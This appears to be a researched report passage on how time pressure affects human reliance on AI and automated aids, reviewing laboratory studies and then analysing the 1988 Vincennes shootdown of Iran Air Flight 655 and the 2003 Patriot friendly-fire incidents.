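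The two-week gap creates another difficulty, because a pathologist who judges the same image twice may give different figures even without advice. The reliance scale counts any change as movement towards the model, even a change away from it, so less consistent estimates under the countdown could raise the score by themselves. Rosbach and colleagues also calculated how well the first estimate and the model's estimate predicted the final one. Under the countdown, the model's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the pathologist's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports their conclusion, although less consistent first estimates would have a similar effect. A second round without AI would have shown how much the estimates change without advice.

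More experienced participants relied on the model less. This protects them from its errors but may also make them reject good advice.

### More reliance or more disagreement

People can also switch to the machine's answer more often without becoming more willing to defer to it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated facial-recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

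Participants changed their answers on 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and on 14.8% after seeing them for ten. The system's help also improved their accuracy most at two seconds. But Hua and colleagues acknowledge that participants' first answers were less accurate at two seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. If one person disagrees with the system on 40 trials and another on 30, and each switches half the time, the first will switch 20 times and the second 15, even though they are equally willing to defer.

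The cases in which the system was wrong provide a better test. In those cases, seeing its answer reduced accuracy at every speed, by 44% of its initial level at two seconds and by 31% at ten. The difference between speeds was not significant, but each person saw only two of the system's errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants had unlimited time to answer and could not look at the faces again. The experiment therefore tested how people use advice after a brief look at the evidence, not whether they skip a check that is still available.

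Hua and colleagues had previously run the experiment with a different set of faces and found no significant effects, possibly because participants were already very accurate without help. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use*, Hua (2023) reports a similar result from 56 students. Shorter viewing times did not significantly reduce the students' accuracy or increase how often they switched to the system's answer. A deadline seems to increase people's reliance on the system only if it makes them worse at the task.

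### Longer tasks

In all of these experiments, people made one quick judgment after another. People who are planning or writing can use a machine in more ways. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), participants acted as a strike planner who matches missiles to missions. When the researchers tightened the time requirements towards the end, participants called on the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they went about solving the problem. A planner who is short of time may ask the computer for more drafts and still rework every one, so the number of requests doesn't show whether people have stopped checking.

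Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tried to measure how much work people hand over to AI. They paid 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour to work and half had four. Software recorded their keystrokes, clicks and screens, and divided the work into steps. A language model estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of those estimated steps that the developer avoided, so a developer who took 60 steps instead of 100 would score (100 − 60) / 100 = 0.4.

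The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit. Developers with one hour used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of the interactions that the researchers classified, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. The one-hour group rejected the output in 15.6% of these interactions, compared with 22.8% for the four-hour group. The groups differed less clearly on more common measures. AI tools wrote a larger share of the code in the one-hour group, but the difference was not quite significant.

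These results are weaker evidence about deadlines than they appear. Padmakumar and colleagues were testing their score, and they chose the time limits because earlier experiments had found that time pressure increases reliance. They took the higher score in the one-hour group as a sign that the score works, so the same result can't also be independent proof that time pressure increases reliance. They also didn't plant errors in the AI's output, so they measured reliance, not over-reliance.

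Both groups reported about the same mental load, 3.63 and 3.56 on the same questionnaire. The one-hour developers apparently handed over more work without feeling more overloaded. They seem more likely to have been budgeting their time than showing poor judgment, although handing over the work may also have kept their load down.

Time pressure can also affect how responsible people feel. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 36 Belgian military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes within either 15 or four seconds, with or without an AI recommendation. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility for the decision at 73.3 with the longer limit and 70.8 with the shorter one. The AI lowered the rating more, from 75.2 to 69.1. The researchers report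 no effect of either the deadline or the AI on how often participants attacked. They interpret the lower ratings as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance, but they do not report how often participants followed wrong recommendations.

### Giving advice after the person has judged alone

If hurried people adopt advice because it saves them from forming a judgment, an obvious remedy is to withhold the advice until they have formed one. Salatino and colleagues describe another luggage-screening study by Rieger's group, in which people had 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect each X-ray. Time pressure reduced accuracy among people working without an aid. It also reduced accuracy among people with an aid when the advice came before the inspection, but not when it came afterwards. Neither arrangement made hurried people more accurate than unhurried ones, and people with an aid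 mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues looked specifically at over-reliance in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). People chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a worse one that still worked 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation straight away, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. People under time pressure had a timer with a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien, but they could take longer.

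In an experiment with 159 people, each person alternated between working with and without timers. Among those who saw the advice first, agreement with wrong or second-best recommendations was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. But once people had worked with timers, they kept working fast after the timers were removed, so the periods without timers were a poor comparison.

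The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 316 people, each of whom had timers either throughout or not at all. This time, over-reliance rose significantly under time pressure among people who saw the advice before answering. With timers, these people also over-relied more than those who saw it after answering. The order made no significant difference without timers.

Over-reliance in this study includes accepting a medicine that worked but was not the best. Average accuracy was similar whether or not people saw the advice first, and under time pressure those who saw it first were faster. Showing the advice first was therefore a reasonable choice in this task, where a second-best answer earned half marks, but it would be a worse choice where a single mistake could be disastrous.

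Answering before seeing the advice also takes longer. In the experiment with alternating timers, people under time pressure averaged 56 seconds per alien when they answered first and 39 seconds when they saw the advice immediately. An operator with 40 seconds to respond would not have time to answer first.

How well the remedy works is also uncertain. In another part of the thesis on face matching, Hua compared 74 people who gave their own answer first with 74 who saw the system's answer alongside the photographs. When the system was wrong, those who answered first were right 64.5% of the time and the others 68.2%, so answering first brought no improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the second group came from an earlier study and neither group faced a deadline. Still, people can abandon an answer they have already given as soon as they see that the system's is different. Asking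 people for their own judgment first probably helps most when they have enough time to form one they can defend.

### Showing the system's reasoning

Showing a system's reasoning could help hurried people check its advice faster, but it could also give them more to read. In the study of uncrewed vehicles by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, people used advice more accurately when they could see more of the reasoning behind it. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether showing more of the reasoning would also reduce the effects of a deadline. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which vehicle to send on a mission.

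More transparency again improved accuracy, and the shorter time limit reduced it, but transparency did not lessen the harm from time pressure. As a hypothetical example, suppose more transparency raises correct use of the advice from 80% to 85% among unhurried people and from 70% to 75% among hurried people. Both groups improve, but the gap between them is still ten percentage points. Salatino and colleagues report that hurried people in this experiment detected fewer of the automation's errors.

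Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can interfere with how people process the additional information. A brief explanation doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Swaroop and colleagues added one line to each recommendation naming the symptom behind it, and over-reliance still rose when people saw the advice first. Rosbach and colleagues showed pathologists which cells the model had detected, along with examples meant to explain its estimate. They warn that these explanations may have increased trust in the model. A hurried person may believe advice because it comes with an explanation, without examining it.

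### When deadlines increase reliance

Deadlines seem most likely to increase reliance when they make people, but not the machine, worse at a task. This would explain why the effect is clearer with hard targets and strict time limits than with easy ones. The advice also needs to save time. Advice shown from the start lets people skip their own analysis, whereas advice that arrives after they have done the analysis gives them more to consider. In reviewing earlier work, Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the advice. Time pressure sometimes increased reliance and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began.

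In the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, those who over-relied most in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half as well. People also kept working hurriedly after the timers were gone, so a team that gets used to approving advice quickly during a rush may continue to do so when there is time to check.

None of these participants was in danger, though some played roles in which lives would have been at stake. The experimenters also kept the aid equally reliable whether or not people were hurried. In a real emergency, an aid's accuracy could fall from 95% to 60% as time ran short, and an operator who relied on it more because of its good record would do worse.

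## The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had too little time, too much to do and good reason to be afraid. Their radar accurately showed the aircraft climbing as it approached the ship, but several of them believed it was descending to attack them, and their captain fired two missiles at it. This belief was the crew's most puzzling mistake, and it contradicted their automated system, although people often describe the shootdown as a case of automation bias.

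The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains the findings of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the US frigate Stark by mistake. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and US commanders had warned their crews to expect trouble around the Fourth of July. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. At 10:13 Iranian time, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the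 boats. The two ships were still firing when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late.

| Iranian time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by the ship (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the airliner. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The ship sends its first radio warning. |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military identification signal and a possible F-14. |
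| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire. |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, an operator reports that the aircraft is descending. |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles, which reach the airliner at 8 miles and 13,500 feet. |

Captain Will Rogers was directing the gun battle and left the aircraft mostly to an air-warfare officer beside him. At 10:20 one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose equipment fell to the floor of the combat information centre, where the officers were running both engagements. Around this time another officer saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

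Nobody on the aircraft answered the ship's warnings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci counted 12. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to the international distress frequency, because they were busy with the climb and with air traffic control. He also found the warnings ambiguous, since a pilot who heard one could not be sure which aircraft it was for. One of the last was addressed to an "Iranian F-14".

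Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. Crist estimated that the final decision took less than a minute. Rogers had let the aircraft come closer than 20 miles because the ship had not detected F-14 radar signals from it.

### Accurate data and human labels

Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, combined a long-range radar with computers, weapons and displays, and could track several hundred aircraft and ships at once. Its tapes show that Flight 655 climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, and that the system received only a civilian identification code from the aircraft.

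Aegis did not identify aircraft types. Crowe stressed that this remained a matter for human judgment, and the radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. An operator applied the "assumed enemy" label as the airliner flew out over the water. After the report of a possible F-14, another crew member typed "F-14" as a tag beside the airliner's symbol on one of the large screens that the senior officers watched. From then on, those officers saw a colleague's guess alongside the radar's measurements.

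The large screens could not show altitude as it changed. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an officer had to compare successive figures on a small text read-out on a console. One of the large screens showed the airliner's route, an airway 20 miles wide, as a single line. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of the airway, although it was well inside the boundary.

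The crew had used the correct altitudes for most of the flight. In their radio warnings to the aircraft, they gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which matched the system's data. Fogarty found that the altitudes reported to Rogers were also correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away.

### The military identification signal

Warships check an unknown aircraft by sending a coded radio signal that triggers an automatic reply from its transponder. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft can reply in Mode III. Flight 655 was replying in Mode III, but at 10:20 the operator responsible for identification reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

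The US Department of Defense investigators thought the signal might have come from a different aircraft. They reconstructed the error as follows:

1. The operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas. This placed an interrogation window over the airport, and his equipment displayed replies that came from inside the window.
2. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the window stayed where it was, because the operator had to move it by hand. He kept the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds.
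3. Atmospheric conditions that day had created a duct, a layer of air that bends radio waves along the surface of the sea and carries them further than usual. A reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could therefore have reached the ship.
4. If it did, the reply would have appeared on the operator's equipment while the airliner was still selected, and he would naturally have taken it for the airliner's.

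If an aircraft did send a Mode II signal, nobody identified which one. The main Aegis computer, which automatically matched replies to aircraft, never recorded a Mode II signal from Flight 655.

The crew tried to check the identification. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped track aircraft, said he had interrogated the aircraft again after hearing the report and had received only a Mode III reply. The reply was correct, but he remained convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. Crowe explained that such a reply proved little because an attacker could send a civilian signal as a disguise, or send nothing, as Iranian fighters had done during a battle in April.

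Other evidence that the aircraft was not hostile was just as easy to explain away. It was emitting no fighter radar signals, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. It was in an airway, but an attacker might use one as cover. The aircraft also kept coming and nobody answered, but an airliner whose pilots were not listening would have done the same. Cross-checking can prevent a mistake only if some result would change the decision, and few of the results available to the Vincennes's crew could have changed it.

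### The report of falling altitude

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began calling out updates whenever there was a gap on the crew's internal voice circuit. He said the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The air-warfare officer passed this on to Rogers as fact. Both men had read-outs in front of them that would have shown the altitude rising. Investigators estimated that Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

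Fogarty could not reconcile the report with the tapes, so he called in a Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist. On their advice, he suggested that stress might have contributed heavily, along with "task fixation" and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data. The coordinator seemed to have fitted the data to his belief that an F-14 was attacking, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". Task fixation resembles the attentional narrowing found in laboratory experiments, but here the crew would have been fixated on a belief about the aircraft, not on a machine's advice.

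The investigators also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator might have called out only distances, which others heard as altitudes, or confused the two figures on his read-out. The numbers were similar because the aircraft was then 10 to 15 miles away and 11,000 to 13,000 feet up. A listener who heard "fifteen, twelve, ten" could easily have thought the aircraft was descending from 15,000 feet to 10,000.

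Some crew members who remembered the airliner descending may have been recalling its fall after the missiles struck. Several recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators noted that the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea. The ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so nobody can establish exactly who said what before the launch.

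Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, describes how the Navy's own medical team challenged the stress explanation. The team called it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all misperceive their displays in the same way. Captain Rogers, who had an obvious interest in this conclusion, published the team's passage in his memoir. The argument is strongest if the five reached their beliefs independently, and Crowe doubted that they had. One man shouting over a shared circuit could have misled the others.

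Roberts has a stronger objection to how the explanation spread. Fogarty had offered stress as a possibility, but five psychologists who had read the report then told Congress that failures of judgment under stress had clearly contributed to the shootdown. Congress funded a research programme on decisions under stress. None of this added evidence about what had happened on the ship.

### The reassigned track number

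The rival explanation, which Rogers had given in interviews, involves a second aircraft. Dotterway (1992) set it out in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. US warships shared radar data over a radio link and gave each aircraft a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate Sides reported it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the crew.

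A destroyer then happened to assign track number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack plane over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, and a British warship brought that track into the Vincennes's network. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" According to Rogers, an operator typed in the number and read out the A-6's data instead of the airliner's. The A-6 was descending at 459 knots.

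The tapes partly support this account. At about 10:22, one console displayed track 4474 for five seconds, showing an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit it. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out confusion over the reuse of 4474.

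Dotterway's statistical analysis adds less than it seems to. She compared the altitudes crew members remembered with the times they remembered seeing them, and found only a moderate downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49. When she removed the memories that matched the airliner's actual altitude and two that fitted neither aircraft, the correlation strengthened to −0.84. But removing the memories of a climbing aircraft would tend to leave a stronger downward trend, whatever caused the confusion.

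The track-number account also leaves much unexplained. The published timeline shows only one console calling up the A-6, and only briefly. The same read-out would have shown the A-6 110 miles away, so it is unclear why several people would remember a descending aircraft 10 or 15 miles away. The track number may have led to one false report that others repeated. Dotterway's thesis is not independent of Rogers, who reviewed it for accuracy, and Roberts, who treats it sympathetically, supervised it. Roberts concedes that the dispute may never be settled.

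### Whether it was automation bias

Automation bias requires automated advice, but Aegis did not recommend firing at Flight 655 or classify it as a fighter. Its altitude data contradicted the report that reached Rogers, and relying more on the system would have given him better information about altitude. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used the system's data as his only source.

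The air-warfare officer told investigators that data meant nothing to him at that moment because he "reacted to people", colleagues he knew and considered reliable. Rogers also left the text read-outs to operators, who he said were better trained to read them. He usually did this, so stress alone cannot explain why he did not look at the altitude himself.

The identification signal comes closer to automation bias. An operator accepted what his equipment seemed to show without checking that the window was still over the aircraft, and the main system's data contradicted his reading. But the equipment probably displayed a genuine reply, which the operator attributed to the wrong aircraft, leading him to infer that this aircraft was an F-14.

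If the track-number explanation is correct, the case is even closer to one of reliance on automated advice. Someone would have accepted computer data about the wrong aircraft when selecting the airliner's symbol would have exposed the mistake. Even then, the system would have returned the data for the number entered, and the error would lie in a design that changed a track number without telling the people using it.

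### Who was free to check

Dotterway argued that the command organisation mattered more than stress, because it left almost nobody able to correct a mistake. She drew on the concept of negative feedback, in which information about a deviation triggers a correction, as when a pilot steers a drifting plane back on course. She found only one clear attempt at such a correction on the Vincennes, the officer's call that the aircraft might be commercial.

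Before the ship reached the Gulf, Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside him for expert advice. A less experienced officer took over the post that normally coordinated air defence. The trusted officer also had to report by radio to the task force commander on the air and surface situations. US Department of Defense investigators agreed that these duties reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently. They added that the tactical information coordinator regarded the new air-defence coordinator as weak and had begun to take the lead.

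The task force commander's approval was not an independent check either. He agreed that the Vincennes could fire, after telling its crew to warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link and knew only what the ship's crew told him. Having a second person did not help Skitka's two-person crews. The Vincennes had far more people, but most were busy, and many were listening to the same overloaded voice circuit.

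Organisation and stress are largely compatible explanations. A badly placed check may work in a drill but fail when the person responsible for it is talking on the radio during a gun battle. Dotterway shows how the ship's arrangements could have let an error through, but not that the error would have occurred without the battle.

### The Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner with simpler equipment. Two crew members recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner and said they had reported this to an officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described people yelling about a commercial aircraft. The ship's captain, Commander David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

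Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, argues that the contrast between the two ships counts against Aegis. In his view, the Sides's crew were free to try out different interpretations of the data, while the Vincennes's crew had trained to run an elaborate system of control and kept to the script they were already following. He suggests that the shootdown might not have happened without Aegis.

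The two ships were in different circumstances, although Rochlin writes at one point that they were in "precisely the same circumstances". The airliner was heading for the Vincennes and would pass the Sides at a distance, and only the Vincennes was fighting gunboats. Rochlin says elsewhere that the Sides's crew were under less pressure. Comparing the two ships therefore cannot separate the effect of equipment from that of danger and workload.

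Carlson could dismiss the threat without knowing whether the aircraft was an airliner, because one of his reasons was that F-14s had little known ability to attack ships. In a letter that Dotterway quotes, he recalled wondering aloud in disbelief when the Vincennes announced its intention to fire. But he did not press for another look at the identification signals, which he thought might have given him grounds to object.

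### Double-checking in battle

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no punishment. Crowe went further and held Iran mainly responsible, partly because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner take off towards it. Later reporting challenged parts of the official account. Roberts writes that the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters and that no merchant ship was under attack for it to defend. If so, the crew faced an emergency partly because of where their ship had gone.

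The officials disagreed about cross-checking. Crist blamed the air-warfare officer for not glancing at his own console, even though the reports he was hearing must have sounded increasingly hysterical. Crist issued him a letter of censure. Crowe replied that it is "impossible in the heat of battle to double check every piece of data", and that senior officers must rely on their teams. Carlucci had the letter withdrawn.

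Crowe's point is true, but Crist had complained about only one piece of data. Checking it would have taken a few seconds, and an error could kill everyone on the aircraft. A person with little time for checks should make that one and skip others. Crowe accepted much of this in the same comments, where he wrote that senior air-warfare officers should confirm important reports, such as a falling altitude, particularly when the captain is about to fire.

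Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. The task force commander had agreed to the attack before anyone told Rogers that the aircraft was descending, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal", and Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. Rogers testified that it was one piece of information among many. If Crowe was right, checking the altitude would have been quick and accurate, but Rogers would have fired even knowing that the aircraft was climbing.

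Rochlin accepted that stress contributed but rejected it as an excuse. He argued that confusion and fear are normal in battle, so a warship that cannot work properly under them has failed as a weapon, however well its electronics perform. This is a fair standard for designers. It also exposes a weakness in the official account, which praised Aegis for working as designed and treated the crew's misunderstanding of it as a separate matter.

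The official recommendations addressed that separation. After visiting a mock-up of the Aegis control room, Crowe recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could find crucial information without switching between screens. He proposed showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the same screen and finding a way to make the interrogation window follow the selected aircraft. These changes would make errors easier to notice. They might not have persuaded the coordinator, who already had the correct altitude in front of him, but they would have let everyone else see that he was wrong.

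The shootdown is good evidence that a crew can remain mistaken despite having accurate data when the people who could check it are busy and trust one another's reports. It does not show how readily a frightened crew accepts a machine's wrong classification, because Aegis never gave the Vincennes crew one. Patriot missile crews did receive wrong classifications from their system in 2003.

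## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles at threats. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Both times the system reported an enemy missile that did not exist, and soldiers with very little time acted on the report.

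This is nearly the reverse of what happened in 1988. The Vincennes's system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew came to believe otherwise, and relying more on the system's data might have saved Flight 655. The Patriot crews acted on a classification that was wrong, so relying less on the system might have saved the two jets.

### Firing by consent and firing unless vetoed

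Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

The modes differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose an operator needs 40 seconds to check a target and the system is ready to fire after 30. In semi-automatic mode, the operator can finish checking, at the risk of being hit if the threat is real. In automatic mode, the system fires ten seconds before the check is complete, unless the operator vetoes the launch on suspicion alone.

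In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes in crowded skies, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army initially told crews not to use the mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army was pleased with the results and kept using it.

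In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, operators with a veto spent longer on their checks, so a veto doesn't necessarily make people careless. But a veto is useful only if the operator has time to reach a judgment.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide what to do. They sent an electronic identification request, received no reply and fired.

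The computer had classified the jet by its flight profile and its failure to identify itself. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Several checks could have exposed the mistake:

| Check | What happened |
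|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply. |
| Unencrypted identification signal (Mode 1) | The battery did not have the codes loaded. |
| Wider air picture from battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery. |
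| Watching the flight path for longer | The crew fired before the path changed. |

The Tornado's transponder had passed a test before take-off. The most likely explanation for its failure to respond is a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without identification. If the loss of power disabled the whole transponder, the Mode 1 codes would not have helped either.

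The Patriot crew's cross-check added little. The computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile, so asking again mostly repeated the same evidence. That evidence was also weak. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Mode 4 identification "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. One reason, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), was that transponders jammed when they received too many requests.

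It is debatable whether the Patriot crew over-relied on the system, because the only check they had left was to wait. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but if it had been a real missile, a crew that waited might have died.

US Central Command found no negligence in the downing of the Tornado jet. It attributed the misidentification to the jet's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had contributed but listed seven other factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery's settings, rules, training, isolation and identification procedures.

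### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned them to ready. This restored a form of human consent, but the soldier who returned the launchers to ready could easily mistake that step for routine preparation.

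On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. A launcher fired, and with no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to an F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to an aircraft carrier.

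Central Command's account differs somewhat. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the matching reports made them "increasingly confident". The Post says the command centre ordered a launch. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as writing that the centre violated procedures by ordering a battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version.

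The agreement between the batteries may have been weak evidence that they were tracking a missile. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks", the false trajectories of ballistic missiles. Postol describes how this could happen in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, though he calls his explanation of the cause a guess. If the guess is right, the same interference could have misled both batteries.

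Operators could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had not done so, a recommendation Hawley considers unfair hindsight. White's father told reporters that the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Time pressure and the other causes

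More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but only because its flight path was about to change. The Patriot crew would have learned nothing from another minute with the same symbol and the same silent transponder. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft without any extra time, since the Ministry of Defence concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Faulty identification is therefore the clearest single cause of the shootdown, though the short deadline left the crew less chance to correct the error.

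Haste may explain the careless order and the violated procedures in the F/A-18 shootdown, but an officer who remembered which mode the batteries were in could have given a safer order just as quickly. This suggests that training and a confusing arrangement of controls contributed at least as much as time pressure.

Heavy workload hardly features in either account. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Long quiet periods make it hard to stay alert, and Hawley argues that people who have only been monitoring a system are slow to regain their grasp of what is happening. Nobody measured how frightened the crews were, but fear may have played some part, since the Tornado appeared to the Patriot crew as a missile aimed at them.

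A third incident shows more directly how danger can lead people to hand over control. Government Executive reports that one Patriot crew left their system on automatic so that they could take cover. This was sensible, but it left nobody to use the veto. The radar misidentified a US F-16 as an enemy, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody.

Investigators disagree about how poor the training was. The Ministry of Defence considered the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but found that their training had focused on generic threats and covered false alarms too little. Crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley thinks training was also too short. He writes that after 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews and judged them by how well they performed rote drills. The Army briefing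 said that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the sky.

The Army trusted the Patriot system despite its errors in testing. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or taught operators about it. Operators had learned to trust the system instead. Pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

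That trust would have made more sense in the war the Army had prepared for. A habit of firing quickly could save many lives in a mass missile attack but could still be a poor choice when nearly everything overhead is friendly. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot crews successfully engaged eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably the ninth too. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, but by Hawley's count those were two of only 11 Patriot engagements, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and the crews had made the same two mistakes, only 0.2% of engagements would have been wrong.

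Hawley identifies unwarranted trust as a major contributor to the shootdowns and wants crews with enough expertise to know when to doubt the machine. *Machine Failing* instead blames a development process that brought in operators' views too late, and doubts that even experienced crews could have done much with so little time and information. The second view seems stronger for the Tornado, because expertise would not have made the transponder reply. However, an expert might have waited longer, and the F/A-18 case depended on something an expert would have known.

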